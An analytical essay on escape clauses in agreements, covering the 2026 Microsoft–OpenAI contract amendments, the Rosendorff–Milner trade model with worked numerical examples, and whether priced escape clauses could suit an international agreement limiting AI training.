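Two months later they amended the contract again. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft kept its licence to models and products through 2032, the date set the previous October, but the licence was no longer exclusive. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

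Willison reads the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause, "as far as I can tell". Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, agrees, and writes that the panel is gone too. The panel probably is gone, since it would have little left to decide. But the announcement does not mention AGI or the panel, and it leaves open whether Microsoft's access to research methods still ends early if OpenAI reaches AGI before 2030.

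Under the published terms, neither company gains or loses anything from a declaration of AGI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that September and ARC Prize declined to call it AGI, no payment the companies had disclosed depended on whether the model was AGI.

The drawback is that the dates will stay the same however fast the technology advances. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2027, it must still pay Microsoft a share of the proceeds until 2030 or until it reaches the cap. An invented example shows how the companies might have weighed this. Suppose the payments are 4 a year, and that under the old terms each year's payment is followed by a 20% chance that the panel verifies AGI and the payments stop. OpenAI would expect to make five payments, or 20 in total, the same as under a fixed term of five years. If it put the yearly chance at 50%, it would expect to pay only 8 under the old terms and would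 want something worth 12 in return for accepting the fixed term. If it put the chance at 10%, it would expect to pay 40 under the old terms, so the fixed term would save it 20.

Along with the fixed dates, OpenAI received the cap and the freedom to sell through any cloud company. These could have been worth more to it than an early end to the payments, so its acceptance of fixed dates does not show that it did not expect a panel to verify AGI soon.

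### Other reasons to drop the clause

The panel never ruled, so the case does not prove that verification failed. The companies gave only general reasons for changing the contract in 2026, such as simplicity and greater predictability, and they had several commercial motives.

One was OpenAI's planned sale of shares to the public, which Field mentions as background. Investors want to know how much of a company's revenue it must hand over and for how long. A payment that might end next year or never, depending on a panel's view of AGI, would have been awkward to explain to them and much harder to value than a capped payment that ends in 2030.

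The cloud deals were more urgent. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, reports that OpenAI had already arranged to use Google's cloud, and that in February Amazon had become the outside distributor of OpenAI's platform for AI agents and planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal. The April amendment allowed what OpenAI was already doing. It also ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, which had been due to last until AGI. The cloud deals alone could therefore explain why the companies removed one of the remaining links to AGI.

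Ordinary bargaining may explain much of the rest. Futurism reports that in the 2025 talks the companies disagreed over the AGI clause, Microsoft's stake, and the rights to Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI was buying. Microsoft's bankers valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's bankers valued it at $353 billion, according to GeekWire. By 2026 the two companies also needed each other less. Foley quotes analysts who note that Microsoft was working with Anthropic, and that a looser agreement might calm regulators worried about customers being locked in.

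The difficulty of proving AGI still seems to have mattered, and the better evidence comes from October 2025, when Microsoft secured both a stricter test and rights to models built after AGI. Those rights meant that much less depended on the test's result. Microsoft would have needed them less if it had fully trusted the panel, although any company that could trade away a veto might have asked for them.

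### What two countries could copy

Countries could likewise make less depend on a doubtful finding. If a treaty body had to rule on whether capabilities had jumped, its first ruling could trigger a short halt or extra inspections, with larger obligations only after further evidence. An expiry date could limit how long a wrong ruling stayed in force. The treaty should also name the body's members and the test they will apply, because both are harder to agree on once one side expects to lose.

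The companies had a court that could order payment and an easy way to compensate each other, both of which countries mostly lack. In the October agreement, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. If a declaration had saved OpenAI $1 billion in payments to Microsoft and the whole saving had added to OpenAI's value, Microsoft's shares would have gained $270 million, so Microsoft would have lost only $730 million overall. Rival governments have no comparable stake in each other, and some would regard a partner's gain as their own loss.

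OpenAI's incentives were also the opposite of those a country would have under a safety agreement. OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI, so it made sense for a panel to wait for a declaration and then check that it was not premature. Under a safety agreement, a country that declared a jump in capability would have to halt its own training, so a panel that waited for a declaration might never meet. Countries would need a body that could open an inquiry on its own initiative or at another member's request, with access to the models and records.

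The companies could also drop the clause without asking anyone it was meant to benefit. The clause kept AGI out of Microsoft's licence, which left the nonprofit's board free to decide how to use AGI, and OpenAI's charter commits it to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Two governments could likewise remove protections for other countries from an agreement without asking those countries.

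Fixed dates are also a worse substitute when the clause concerns danger. If AGI arrives earlier than Microsoft and OpenAI expected, one of them will have paid too much or received too little. If two countries agreed to a review in 2030 instead of a promise to halt, they would have no agreed response to a dangerous system that appeared in 2027.

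## Escape clauses with a price: the Rosendorff–Milner model

Microsoft and OpenAI switched from a condition they could not easily prove to fixed dates, which bind both sides whatever happens. Trade agreements usually handle surprises with an escape clause, which lets a government temporarily suspend an obligation without breaching or leaving the agreement. For example, a government whose steelmakers suddenly lose sales to imports can raise its steel tariff for a few years.

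If the clause applies only in an emergency, somebody has to decide what counts as one, and the litigation over "unforeseen developments" shows how hard that is. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, analyse a clause that avoids this question by letting a country escape whenever it likes, provided it visibly bears a cost each time, called the price of escape. A country will pay this price under severe pressure but not for a small advantage.

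### A shock that only one government sees

In the model, two countries trade with each other and reset their trade barriers each year. Each government cares about its consumers, its tariff revenue and its firms' profits, and gives those profits a weight that reflects the firms' political influence. Rosendorff and Milner deliberately leave open what changes that weight. The cause could be a fall in import prices, a new production method or a reform of campaign finance. Each government learns its own weight at the start of the year but not its partner's, and neither can predict next year's.

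A government gets P if both countries keep their barriers low and N if both raise them. If only one raises its barriers, that country gets D and its partner gets S. Because D > P > N > S, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation to raise barriers, B = D − P, grows with the firms' influence, so a political shock makes cheating more attractive.

Suppose that cooperation gives each country a payoff of 10. A country that raises its barriers lowers its partner's payoff by 10 and raises its own by 1 in an ordinary year (80% of years) or by 8 in a year with a large shock (the other 20%). The table shows one country's payoffs, with the ordinary year first and the large-shock year second. The middle row is for the escape clause, introduced below, whose price is k.

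| What the country does | Partner's barriers are low | Partner's barriers are high |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the agreement | P = 10 | S = 0 |
| Escapes and pays k | D − k = 11 − k or 18 − k | N − k = 1 − k or 8 − k |
| Breaks the agreement | D = 11 or 18 | N = 1 or 8 |

If both countries always raised their barriers, each would average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 a year.

### Cooperation without an escape clause

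Suppose first that there is no escape clause and that any breach ends cooperation for good, a threat that game theorists call a grim trigger. A country that breaks the agreement gains B this year but loses an average of 10 − 2.4 = 7.6 in every later year. With a discount factor of δ, those losses are worth 7.6δ/(1 − δ) today. The agreement must survive the worst years as well as the ordinary ones, so the losses have to outweigh the largest temptation:

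δ ≥ max B / (P − N + max B) = 8 / (7.6 + 8) = 0.513

Countries with a discount factor of 0.4 would keep the agreement in ordinary years and break it the first time either suffered a large shock. The chance of that is 1 − 0.8² = 36% a year, so the agreement has an 11% chance of lasting five years.

### The third option

The escape clause lets a country raise its barriers, pay k, and return to cooperation the following year. Its partner does not retaliate, partly because it may want to use the clause itself one day. Only a country that raises its barriers without paying sets off the grim trigger.

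A country now has two ways to cheat. In an ordinary year it can break the agreement, which gains it B. In a year when it would otherwise use the escape clause, it can raise its barriers without paying, which saves it k. Its gain from cheating is therefore the smaller of B and k. However large the shock, cheating never gains a country more than k, because it could have raised the same barriers legally by paying k.

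At any price between 1 and 8, countries in the example keep the agreement in ordinary years and escape after a large shock. Each averages the 10 from cooperation, plus 8 − k in the 20% of years when it escapes, minus 10 in the 20% of years when its partner does:

10 + 0.2 × (8 − k) − 0.2 × 10 = 9.6 − 0.2k

This exceeds the 2.4 that each would average without an agreement by 7.2 − 0.2k. A country will pay the price if k is no more than the discounted value of that advantage:

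k ≤ (7.2 − 0.2k) × δ/(1 − δ)

With a price just above 1, the advantage is about 7 a year and the condition becomes 1 ≤ 7δ/(1 − δ). A discount factor of about 0.125 is enough, compared with 0.513 without the clause, so much less patient governments can sustain the agreement.

A government that exaggerates its troubles in an ordinary year gains 1 and pays more than 1, so it has no reason to lie. Nobody therefore has to verify the shock to its steelmakers, and other governments need to know only whether it paid. Rosendorff and Milner have the international institution check the payment and tell the other members about it. The institution does not have to collect the money, because a country that refuses to pay loses the agreement.

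An agreement with the clause can survive even a single shock much larger than anyone expected. If the temptation were 80 one year and then returned to its usual pattern, an agreement without an escape clause would need a discount factor of 0.913 to survive. With the clause, the country would gain no more by refusing to pay than it would after a shock of 8, so the same price would still work.

### Prices that are too low or too high

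The price must be high enough to discourage casual use and low enough that countries will pay it. Rosendorff and Milner call the upper limit K, the price at which a country is indifferent between paying to escape and breaking the agreement for good. With a discount factor δ of 0.4, δ/(1 − δ) is 2/3, and the condition above gives a K of about 4.2.

| Price | Ordinary year | Year of a large shock | Result for each country |
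|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Would escape | Would escape | An average of 1.9, so both prefer no agreement |
| 1.1 | Keeps the agreement | Escapes | An average of 9.38 |
| 4 | Keeps the agreement | Escapes | An average of 8.8 |
| 5 | Keeps the agreement | Breaks it | Cooperation until the first large shock |

At a price of 0.5, both countries would use the escape clause every year, paying for high barriers they could have had for free without the agreement. At a price of 5, using the clause costs more than the agreement's future benefits are worth, so it is useless when a country needs it.

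The ceiling falls as governments become less patient. At a discount factor of 0.2 it is about 1.7, and at 0.125 it meets the floor of 1, so no price is left that satisfies both limits. The best price is near the floor because in this model the payment benefits nobody. Raising the price by 1 costs each country an average of 0.2 a year, and above 1 a higher price deters no more escapes until it reaches 8.

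Before trading begins, the two governments choose the price, k, together. They are identical in the model, so they agree on the price that is best for both. If they differed, a government well protected from domestic pressure would want a higher price than one whose industries could easily sway it. They might then argue over k for a long time, and the paper leaves that negotiation for later research.

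The two countries would also have a reason to cancel a price that goes to nobody, just as they would with the earlier fines paid to third parties. If the escaping country pays its partner instead, that reason disappears, and each country averages 9.6 a year at any workable price. At a discount factor of 0.4, the ceiling then rises from 4.2 to 4.8.

### What escape costs the partner

Rosendorff and Milner compare their clause to the legal theory of efficient breach, which holds that a party should be free to break a contract and pay damages when performance would cost more than it is worth. The comparison is loose because they define cooperation as the pair of trade barriers that gives the two governments the highest combined payoff, already allowing for political pressure. Any departure therefore hurts the partner more than it helps the country that escapes. In the example, a country gains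 8 and its partner loses 10.

The escape clause helps here only by making the agreement last. Countries with a discount factor above 0.513 would do better without it, since they could cooperate every year and get 10 instead of about 9.4. Less patient countries accept some lost cooperation because the agreement would soon collapse without the clause.

The escape clause is designed for temporary pressure, and the model also assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last. If one country suffered a large shock every year, it would escape every year. At a price just above 1, its partner would average about 1.4, less than the 2.4 it could get by leaving. If the country paid the price to its partner, the partner would average more than 2.4 at any price above 1.

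Shocks that hit both countries at once are less of a problem. Rosendorff and Milner say that including them would not change their main result, and in the example the average payoff stays at 9.6 − 0.2k even if large shocks always coincide. In a worldwide recession, however, many governments could use their escape clauses at the same time, and trade could fall sharply without anyone breaking a rule.

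### A discounting error in the proof

Rosendorff and Milner claim that some price can sustain cooperation at any discount factor, however low, which is more than the example supports. The proof in their appendix depends on a comparison between what a country can expect from next year onwards if it cooperates and what it can expect if it breaks the agreement. They discount the second amount by a year but not the first, which makes cooperation look more valuable than it is.

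The mistake is easiest to see for a government with a discount factor of 0, meaning it doesn't care about the future. Such a government would always break the agreement, because it loses nothing it values by doing so. But the printed formula counts next year's 10 in full, which implies that the government would resist a temptation of 8. At a discount factor of 0.4, the formula puts the ceiling at about 15 instead of 4.2. The countries could then cooperate without ever using the clause, which contradicts the paper's own condition for cooperation without one.

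If both amounts are discounted by a year, the formula matches that condition whenever nobody escapes. But the proof then guarantees only that a price of zero works at every discount factor. With a price of zero, everyone escapes every year and gets 2.4, the same as with no agreement. In the example, no positive price works if the discount factor is below 0.125.

The central result still holds after the correction, because 0.125 is far below 0.513. The error matters more for the claim that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. James Fearon argued that countries bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for a long time. Rosendorff and Milner reply that a country unhappy with its share can later use the clause, so it has less reason to hold out. Their reply is plausible, but their formal proof does not model this bargaining. It shows only that the clause makes cooperation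 possible at more discount factors. In the example, the corrected range with the clause is everything above 0.125 instead of everything above 0.

### Three ways to make escape costly

The model assumes a visible price, but governments rarely pay each other cash for raising a tariff. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, ask what else could make escape costly. Escape also has another purpose in their model, where a temporary tariff increase can benefit the two countries jointly when the importing government is under political pressure.

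An example with two levels of pressure illustrates their formulas. Tariffs are measured in units where 0.167 stops all trade. An unrestrained government that gives its import-competing firms no extra weight would choose a tariff of 0.05, while the best tariff for the two countries together is zero. If it counts those firms' profits one and a half times, it would choose 0.125, and the best joint tariff is about 0.105. An ideal agreement would therefore cap tariffs at zero in ordinary times and at 0.105 under pressure.

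If escape is free, this agreement fails. A government under no pressure can claim the higher limit and set the 0.05 it wanted all along. Every government does the same, so the lower limit restrains nobody. Bagwell and Staiger prove that a free escape clause is never better than the best single limit. Their result holds even if the partner can see the pressure, as long as it cannot verify how strong the pressure is.

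One remedy is to require a government that uses the escape clause to apply exactly the higher tariff, rather than any tariff up to it. At exactly 0.105, a government under no pressure does slightly worse than with no tariff, because its consumers lose more than its firms and treasury gain. It therefore has no reason to pretend to be under pressure, while a government that is under pressure still prefers to escape. The rule requires no payment, but it works only if governments under little pressure do worse with the higher tariff.

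If each government pays its partner an amount that rises with its tariff at the right rate, and governments are patient enough, each will choose the tariff that is jointly best given the pressure it faces. In Rosendorff and Milner's model the price is a single fixed amount, so it can influence whether a government uses the escape clause but not how high it then sets its tariff.

The third remedy is a waiting period. Under the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards, a government that has protected an industry must generally wait as long as that protection lasted before protecting the industry again. Bagwell and Staiger show that losing the right to escape next time can itself deter a government from escaping now. In the earlier example, suppose escape is free but a country that uses it must wait a year before using it again. For a country with a discount factor of 0.9, next year's right is worth about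 1.2 because a large shock may come, so the country saves the right rather than using it for a gain of 1.

Countries must be more patient for waiting periods to work than for payments to work. At a discount factor of 0.4, the right to escape next year is worth only about 0.6 to the country, so it would use the escape clause now for a gain of 1. If a large shock then arrived during the waiting period, the country would have no legal way to escape and would break the agreement.

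Retaliation can take the place of a payment for using an escape clause. Martin and Vergote (2008) find that sufficiently patient governments with private information can always use retaliation to raise their joint welfare. Here it discourages a government from claiming too readily to be under pressure, much as a cash payment would, rather than punishing a breach. However, a retaliatory tariff may also harm the country that imposes it.

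### An arbitrator who is sometimes right

Under a fixed price, a country pays the same amount whether or not its emergency is real. If a tribunal can get even imperfect information about the emergency, the price can depend on what it finds. Beshkar (2016), in *Arbitration and Renegotiation in Trade Agreements*, models a tribunal whose information is right more often than not. The tribunal decides whether to authorise a higher tariff and how much the affected exporter may retaliate if the importing country exceeds the authorised tariff.

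A simplified version of the earlier example shows what the tribunal adds. Suppose the tribunal can tell an ordinary year from a large shock 80% of the time. It charges an escaping country nothing if it finds a large shock and 1.25 if it finds an ordinary year. A country that escapes in an ordinary year gains 1 and expects to pay 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, so a charge slightly above 1.25 deters it. A country with a large shock expects to pay only 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25, a quarter of what it would pay under a fixed price.

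This saving requires countries to be a little more patient, because a country that has suffered a large shock will sometimes lose before the tribunal and must then be willing to pay 1.25. The minimum discount factor therefore rises from 0.125 to about 0.149. If the tribunal were right only half the time, the charge would have to be 2, and an honest country would expect to pay 1, the same as with no tribunal.

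Beshkar finds that the best damages do not fully compensate the exporter. Governments in his model can compensate each other only through tariffs, which is wasteful, so they should use no more retaliation than they need to prevent unjustified escapes. In the example, a price just above 1 is enough to prevent these escapes, although the partner loses 10. A price of 10 would compensate the partner fully, but no country would pay it for a gain of 8.

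For the same reason, he argues against requiring the partner's consent to an escape. A partner that can refuse will demand compensation for at least its full loss, and probably a share of the gain. Maggi and Staiger, by contrast, find that a right of refusal can be best when the parties face little uncertainty. Beshkar attributes the disagreement mainly to different assumptions about how governments compensate each other.

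In Beshkar's model, a more accurate tribunal makes possible a more ambitious agreement, in which countries accept lower tariffs in ordinary times and allow larger increases under pressure. This could explain why governments gave up some of their rights to compensation when they created the WTO, which had a stronger tribunal than the GATT. Bagwell and Staiger also consider that explanation, but they are more cautious about removing compensation because it may have kept governments honest.

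In the model, even when the tribunal finds that a country is under pressure, the best ruling authorises only part of the increase that country wants. The country then exceeds the limit and accepts some retaliation. Two things people often criticise about the WTO, the high success rate of complainants and the occasional defiance of rulings, could therefore occur in a well-designed system, although they would also occur in a badly designed one.

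### Cheap and expensive escapes from trade rules

If governments respond to the price of escape, they should use expensive clauses less than cheap ones. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments invoked GATT's main escape clause, Article XIX, only 150 times from 1950 to 1994. They used antidumping rules more than 2,000 times after 1970. These rules let a government put a duty on imports that foreign firms sell below what it considers fair value. (The paper's yearly averages for Article XIX would add up to nearly 170 uses, but the contrast is too large for this to matter.)

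Article XIX was burdensome to use because affected exporters could demand compensation and retaliate if they didn't get it. They had no such right in antidumping cases, since the importing government was accusing the exporter of unfair trade. In the United States, companies and officials started 92 escape-clause cases between 1975 and 1990, and 13 industries received protection. Antidumping and related subsidy cases averaged 92 a year in the early 1980s.

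The comparison fits the theory but does not isolate the effect of price, because Article XIX also had the strictest standard for proving injury, and an antidumping duty can single out one country's exports. Wendy Hansen and Thomas Prusa attribute the American figures to the lower chance of winning an escape-clause case. Rosendorff and Milner reply that the chance was low because protection under the escape clause cost the government more, so officials approved fewer requests, which would produce the same pattern.

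It is also debatable whether antidumping is an escape clause. Officially, it addresses unfair pricing, not political shocks at home. But Tabakis and Zanardi (2016), in *Antidumping Echoing*, note that governments apply the rules with so much discretion that other economists call antidumping "simply a modern form of protection". If those economists are right, the comparison is reasonable, and antidumping may also have been too easy to use, because governments could invoke it without much domestic pressure.

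A third route was the voluntary export restraint, under which an importing government persuaded foreign firms to sell less. The firms could then charge more for each item, which partly compensated them. Bagwell and Staiger point out that this compensation resembles the side payment in their model. The WTO banned these restraints in 1995 and made its formal escape clause easier to use by removing the right to retaliate during the first three years of a lawful safeguard.

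That reform is a better test of the model because it lowered the price of escape. Bown (2002), in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*, notes that countries still did not take up safeguards as quickly as antidumping, and argues for further reform. This is evidence against the simple prediction that a cheaper clause will soon displace its rivals. It does not refute the model, since antidumping remained available and the tribunal's demands for proof of unforeseen developments made safeguards risky to use, so the price of escape also included legal costs and the chance of defeat.

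Exchange-rate agreements provide examples of both kinds of failure. Under the Bretton Woods system, a country could devalue its currency in a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term nobody defined precisely. Rosendorff and Milner write that countries used this option often, which limited cooperation. Under the later European Exchange Rate Mechanism, devaluation became less and less acceptable, and Britain and Italy left in 1992. Both cases fit the model's trade-off between rigidity and stability, but they were chosen because they fit, so they cannot show that how easy or hard it was to escape caused the outcome.

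### Does flexibility deepen cooperation?

The model also implies that governments will promise more when they know they can escape. A simple comparison of countries cannot test this, because a government that plans to open its markets may adopt escape provisions in preparation. *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (Kucik and Reinhardt 2008) uses a statistical method that tries to correct for this. It finds that countries with domestic antidumping laws were significantly more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice.

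The last finding is especially useful because a country could accept a tight limit that it expected to ignore, while lower tariffs in practice suggest that cooperation deepened. The result still depends on how well the statistical correction accounts for why some countries adopted antidumping laws and others did not.

Kucik and Reinhardt test whether having an escape route is associated with deeper cooperation, not whether the route needs a moderate price. Their evidence comes from antidumping, which has a lower price than Article XIX and which governments used far more often. It therefore supports the case for flexibility better than it supports the lower and upper limits on the price in Rosendorff and Milner's model. To test those limits, researchers would need to compare how often countries escaped, and how long the agreements lasted, across similar agreements with different prices of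 escape.

### Why arms-control treaties lack escape clauses

Escape clauses are common in trade agreements but rare in arms control. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and most agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks either allowed withdrawal or expired on a fixed date. None seems to have let a country suspend its obligations temporarily. Rosendorff and Milner infer that leaders face fewer domestic surprises over weapons than over trade, because fewer interest groups take part and the armed forces often help negotiate the treaty.

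Another explanation fits the same facts. In the model, a country that escapes returns to the same game the following year, and its partner loses only that year's 10. A government can restore an old tariff in a day. But a missile built during a suspension still exists when the suspension ends, and so does the knowledge gained by testing it. The partner would then have to bargain with a stronger rival, so a price based on one year's temptation would be too low.

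## Whether a priced escape clause can absorb an AI capability surprise

Like a trade agreement, an agreement to limit AI training could include a priced escape clause. A country could openly exceed the limit for a year, pay the price and then return to it, without anyone having to prove that AI capability had jumped. But the clause works in trade because the pressure to raise tariffs is temporary, the tariff comes down again, everyone can see the payment, and a country that refuses to pay still suffers when cooperation ends. A capability surprise puts each of these conditions in doubt, some more than others.

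### Surprises that last

Rosendorff and Milner assume that each year's political pressure is independent of the previous year's, but discoveries in AI persist. A laboratory that finds a better training method one year will still have it the next year and still be tempted to use it.

How much this matters depends on how long one country has the method to itself. In the earlier tariff example, a partner whose counterpart escapes every year averages about 1.4 a year, compared with 2.4 without an agreement. It might accept this for a while if it expected normal cooperation to return. At a discount factor of 0.4, staying in the agreement through two such years is worth about 4.5 to the partner, and leaving is worth 4. If the escapes would last three years, staying is worth only 3.2, so the partner leaves.

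Leads in AI currently look shorter than that. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of China's. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If those figures are right, the advantage one country gained from many surprises would end well within the time its partner could tolerate. But the figures are for current leads, and a breakthrough that speeds up AI research itself could make a lead grow.

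Once the rival has the method too, both countries want to use the escape clause at the same time. In trade, this makes everyone poorer for a year, but if every country drops its limits on training after the same breakthrough, the agreement stops protecting anyone just when AI has become more capable than its drafters expected.

### What a suspension leaves behind

A country that returns to its training limit after a year of unrestricted training could delete the model it trained, if its partner could confirm that no copy remained. But its scientists would still know what they learned that year, which would make the next run easier.

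Suppose a year of unrestricted training also gives a country a lasting advantage worth 2 in every later year, at its partner's expense. At a discount factor of 0.4, those later gains are worth 1.33 today. Escaping in an ordinary year then gains the country 2.33 instead of 1, so the price must exceed 2.33 to discourage casual use. The ceiling on the price stays at about 4.2 because the country keeps its advantage whether or not it pays.

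Patience usually makes cooperation easier, but here it also makes the lasting advantage more valuable. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later gains are worth 18 and the price must lie between 19 and about 23, so the drafters would have to guess it quite accurately.

The partner may also resume training as soon as the other country does if it expects to fall permanently behind otherwise. In the tariff example, if the partner responded in kind, a country that escaped after a large shock would get 8 minus the price, which is less than the 10 it gets by keeping the agreement. It would never use the clause, and would have to either endure the pressure or cheat secretly.

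Lasting effects may therefore explain the lack of escape clauses in arms control better than low domestic uncertainty, which is Rosendorff and Milner's explanation. Several other cases help show which explanation is better.

Rosendorff and Milner cite research by James Morrow which finds that treaties on prisoners of war often survive frequent violations on the battlefield. Those violations are terrible for the prisoners, but they rarely change which army is stronger, so the other side can safely keep the treaty. Under Bretton Woods, a government did not have to reverse a devaluation, so permanence alone does not rule out an escape clause. Escape clauses seem to have trouble with permanent changes that make one party more dangerous to the other.

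A government may also want to suspend an arms control treaty rather than withdraw from it. Finke notes that Russia, after alleging American violations, announced that it was suspending its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, which has since expired. The case doesn't show that domestic pressure over weapons is common, because Russia's dispute was with another country.

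An AI agreement would distinguish between the two explanations better than any past treaty. Companies, investors, workers and voters all care about AI policy, so domestic uncertainty is high and, on Rosendorff and Milner's account, governments will want escape clauses. If lasting effects are the main obstacle, partners will refuse escape clauses for training but may accept them for obligations that a country can easily resume. A limit on how many customers may use a model is one such obligation, because inspectors could check that the chips used to serve extra customers had gone back to other work.

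### When retaliation comes too late

A country accepts the penalty for using an escape clause because it fears losing the agreement. That fear weakens if an unexpected advance in AI capability could put the country too far ahead for its partner to catch up.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models an AI race that one side can win for good. It sets the value of continued cooperation at 1, and counts losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both as 0. A country that breaks the agreement first does worse than by cooperating if

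value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × chance of winning < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and a race has a 10% risk of catastrophe, the country keeps the agreement unless it has at least a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much, the threshold falls to 56%. These values are assumed, and treating defeat by a rival as equal to catastrophe probably makes the agreement look more stable than it would be. The main difference from the tariff game is that the winner never has to face its partner on equal terms again.

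The tariff example can include that possibility. Suppose that a surprise frees the escaping country from later retaliation with probability q. Its expected loss from refusing to pay is then only 1 − q times as large, and the condition on the price becomes

k ≤ (7.2 − 0.2k) × (1 − q) × δ/(1 − δ)

With a discount factor of 0.4, this gives the following prices. They illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates for any real agreement.

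| Chance that retaliation no longer hurts (q) | Highest workable price |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 |
| 0.25 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Above 0.79 | None |

Above 0.79, a country that has had a capability surprise would pay less than 1 to use the escape clause. But at any price below 1, countries would also use the clause in ordinary years, so the agreement would restrain nobody.

The lasting advantage from the previous example makes this worse because it raises the lowest useful price to 2.33, more than a country would pay if q were 0.5. More patient countries can normally tolerate a much higher q, but at a discount factor of 0.9, the lasting advantage lowers their limit from about 0.98 to about 0.38.

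Secret training has the same effect on the price as a decisive lead, because a partner that does not notice a breach cannot retaliate. If the partner catches half of all breaches, the ceiling is again 2.25. Fast detection also makes a decisive lead less likely. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if each side could check the other's compliance almost continuously, a country that broke the agreement would have to win within hours, which the paper considers not particularly plausible. Nobody has yet built such a verification system between rivals.

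### A pause with a clock

The chance that retaliation comes too late may also rise while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop research into more capable AI but keep building data centres. Their compute doubles every six months, and the pace of research it could support doubles every year.

If the follower secretly resumes research at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen model. Closing the six-month gap takes this long because the follower gets about 81% of its early progress from the leader's ideas, and has fewer of them left to copy as it catches up. If it complies for a year first, it needs only 8.6 months, and if it complies for two years, 5.7. The visible gap between the countries is the same in each case, but the leader has less time to notice a breach and respond.

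Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. Each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 1 from an open race, and 3.2 from a secret advance that the other side does not answer in time. If inspectors catch a cheating country in time, it ends up in the open race and gets 1. A country therefore does no better on average by cheating than by cooperating if the chance of being caught in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

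The less time inspectors have, the higher the monthly detection rate they need to keep that 32% chance of finding a secret programme. At the start they need a rate of 0.032, at which finding one would take about 31 months on average. Inspections cost each country 27 times the monthly rate, and each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay for a rate above 0.056. That rate is high enough only while the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up. After month 18.9 the follower needs less time than that, so deterring a breach costs more than the agreement is worth.

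| Change to the example | Last month in which the countries can sustain the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

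Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer. Gan assumes it cuts the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%, which gives each country more to lose by cheating. The example stops applying at 31.8 months, because the planned 36-month pause would then end before a cheating country could catch up.

These dates come from inputs that Gan chose for illustration, and they are not estimates of how long a real treaty would last. No evidence supports the values the example puts on national survival and control. The game covers a single round of decisions, with no renewal or renegotiation. In the game, nobody can stop or punish a country once it has broken out, and inspectors never raise a false alarm. The example also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to answer a breach by the leader. If that time shrinks too, the pause may last only until month 12.4.

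In the example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader's frozen model, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after its scheduled restart. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use its model to coerce the leader. The dates depend on this assumption.

In Gan's most troubling variation, the leader may be unwilling to retaliate. If a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, as in the scenario behind the example, the leader would rather stay paused than answer a breach. The follower knows this, so monitoring cannot deter it from breaching. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough to make the threat of retaliation credible, but the countries can then sustain the pause only until month 10.4. A very dangerous technology can therefore make the agreement more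 valuable but retaliation less likely.

Gan's model has no escape clause, but a simple calculation suggests how the shrinking response time would affect one. If inspectors keep working at the rate that was enough at the start, their chance of catching a breach in time falls from 32% to 24% after one year and 17% after two. Using those figures as 1 − q in the tariff example lowers the highest workable price from about 1.5 to 1.1 and then to 0.8, which is too low to discourage casual escapes. The exact figures mean little because the two models have different payoffs, but the direction seems more reliable. An escape clause that works when countries sign may stop working during a pause, even if nobody has broken a rule.

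### What a country could pay

Under the GATT's norm of reciprocity, a country that raised one trade barrier was supposed to lower another or accept equivalent barriers abroad. Rosendorff and Milner add that governments that devalued their currencies often also had to impose unpopular spending cuts or tighter credit. A country that wanted to exceed a limit on AI training could also compensate the other parties with something other than money.

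| Price of escape | Can the partner see the payment? | Does it grow with the surprise? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the new method | Yes, but it may be incomplete | Yes |
| Admitting more inspectors | Yes | Somewhat |
| Sharing safety results | Yes, but they may be incomplete | Hardly |
| Surrendering compute | Yes, if the chips are on a register | Yes |
| Forfeiting a bond posted in advance | Yes | Only if the bond consists of compute |

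A country that must disclose a new training method to use the escape clause gives up more the better the method is. Disclosure helps the partner catch up, which would remove much of the country's lasting advantage, but it would also spread the capability that the agreement was meant to contain. The partner might also have trouble telling whether the disclosure left out an important step. It would be safer to disclose only that the capability jump had happened and how the model performed on agreed tests, but a country may then lose too little to be discouraged from using the clause.

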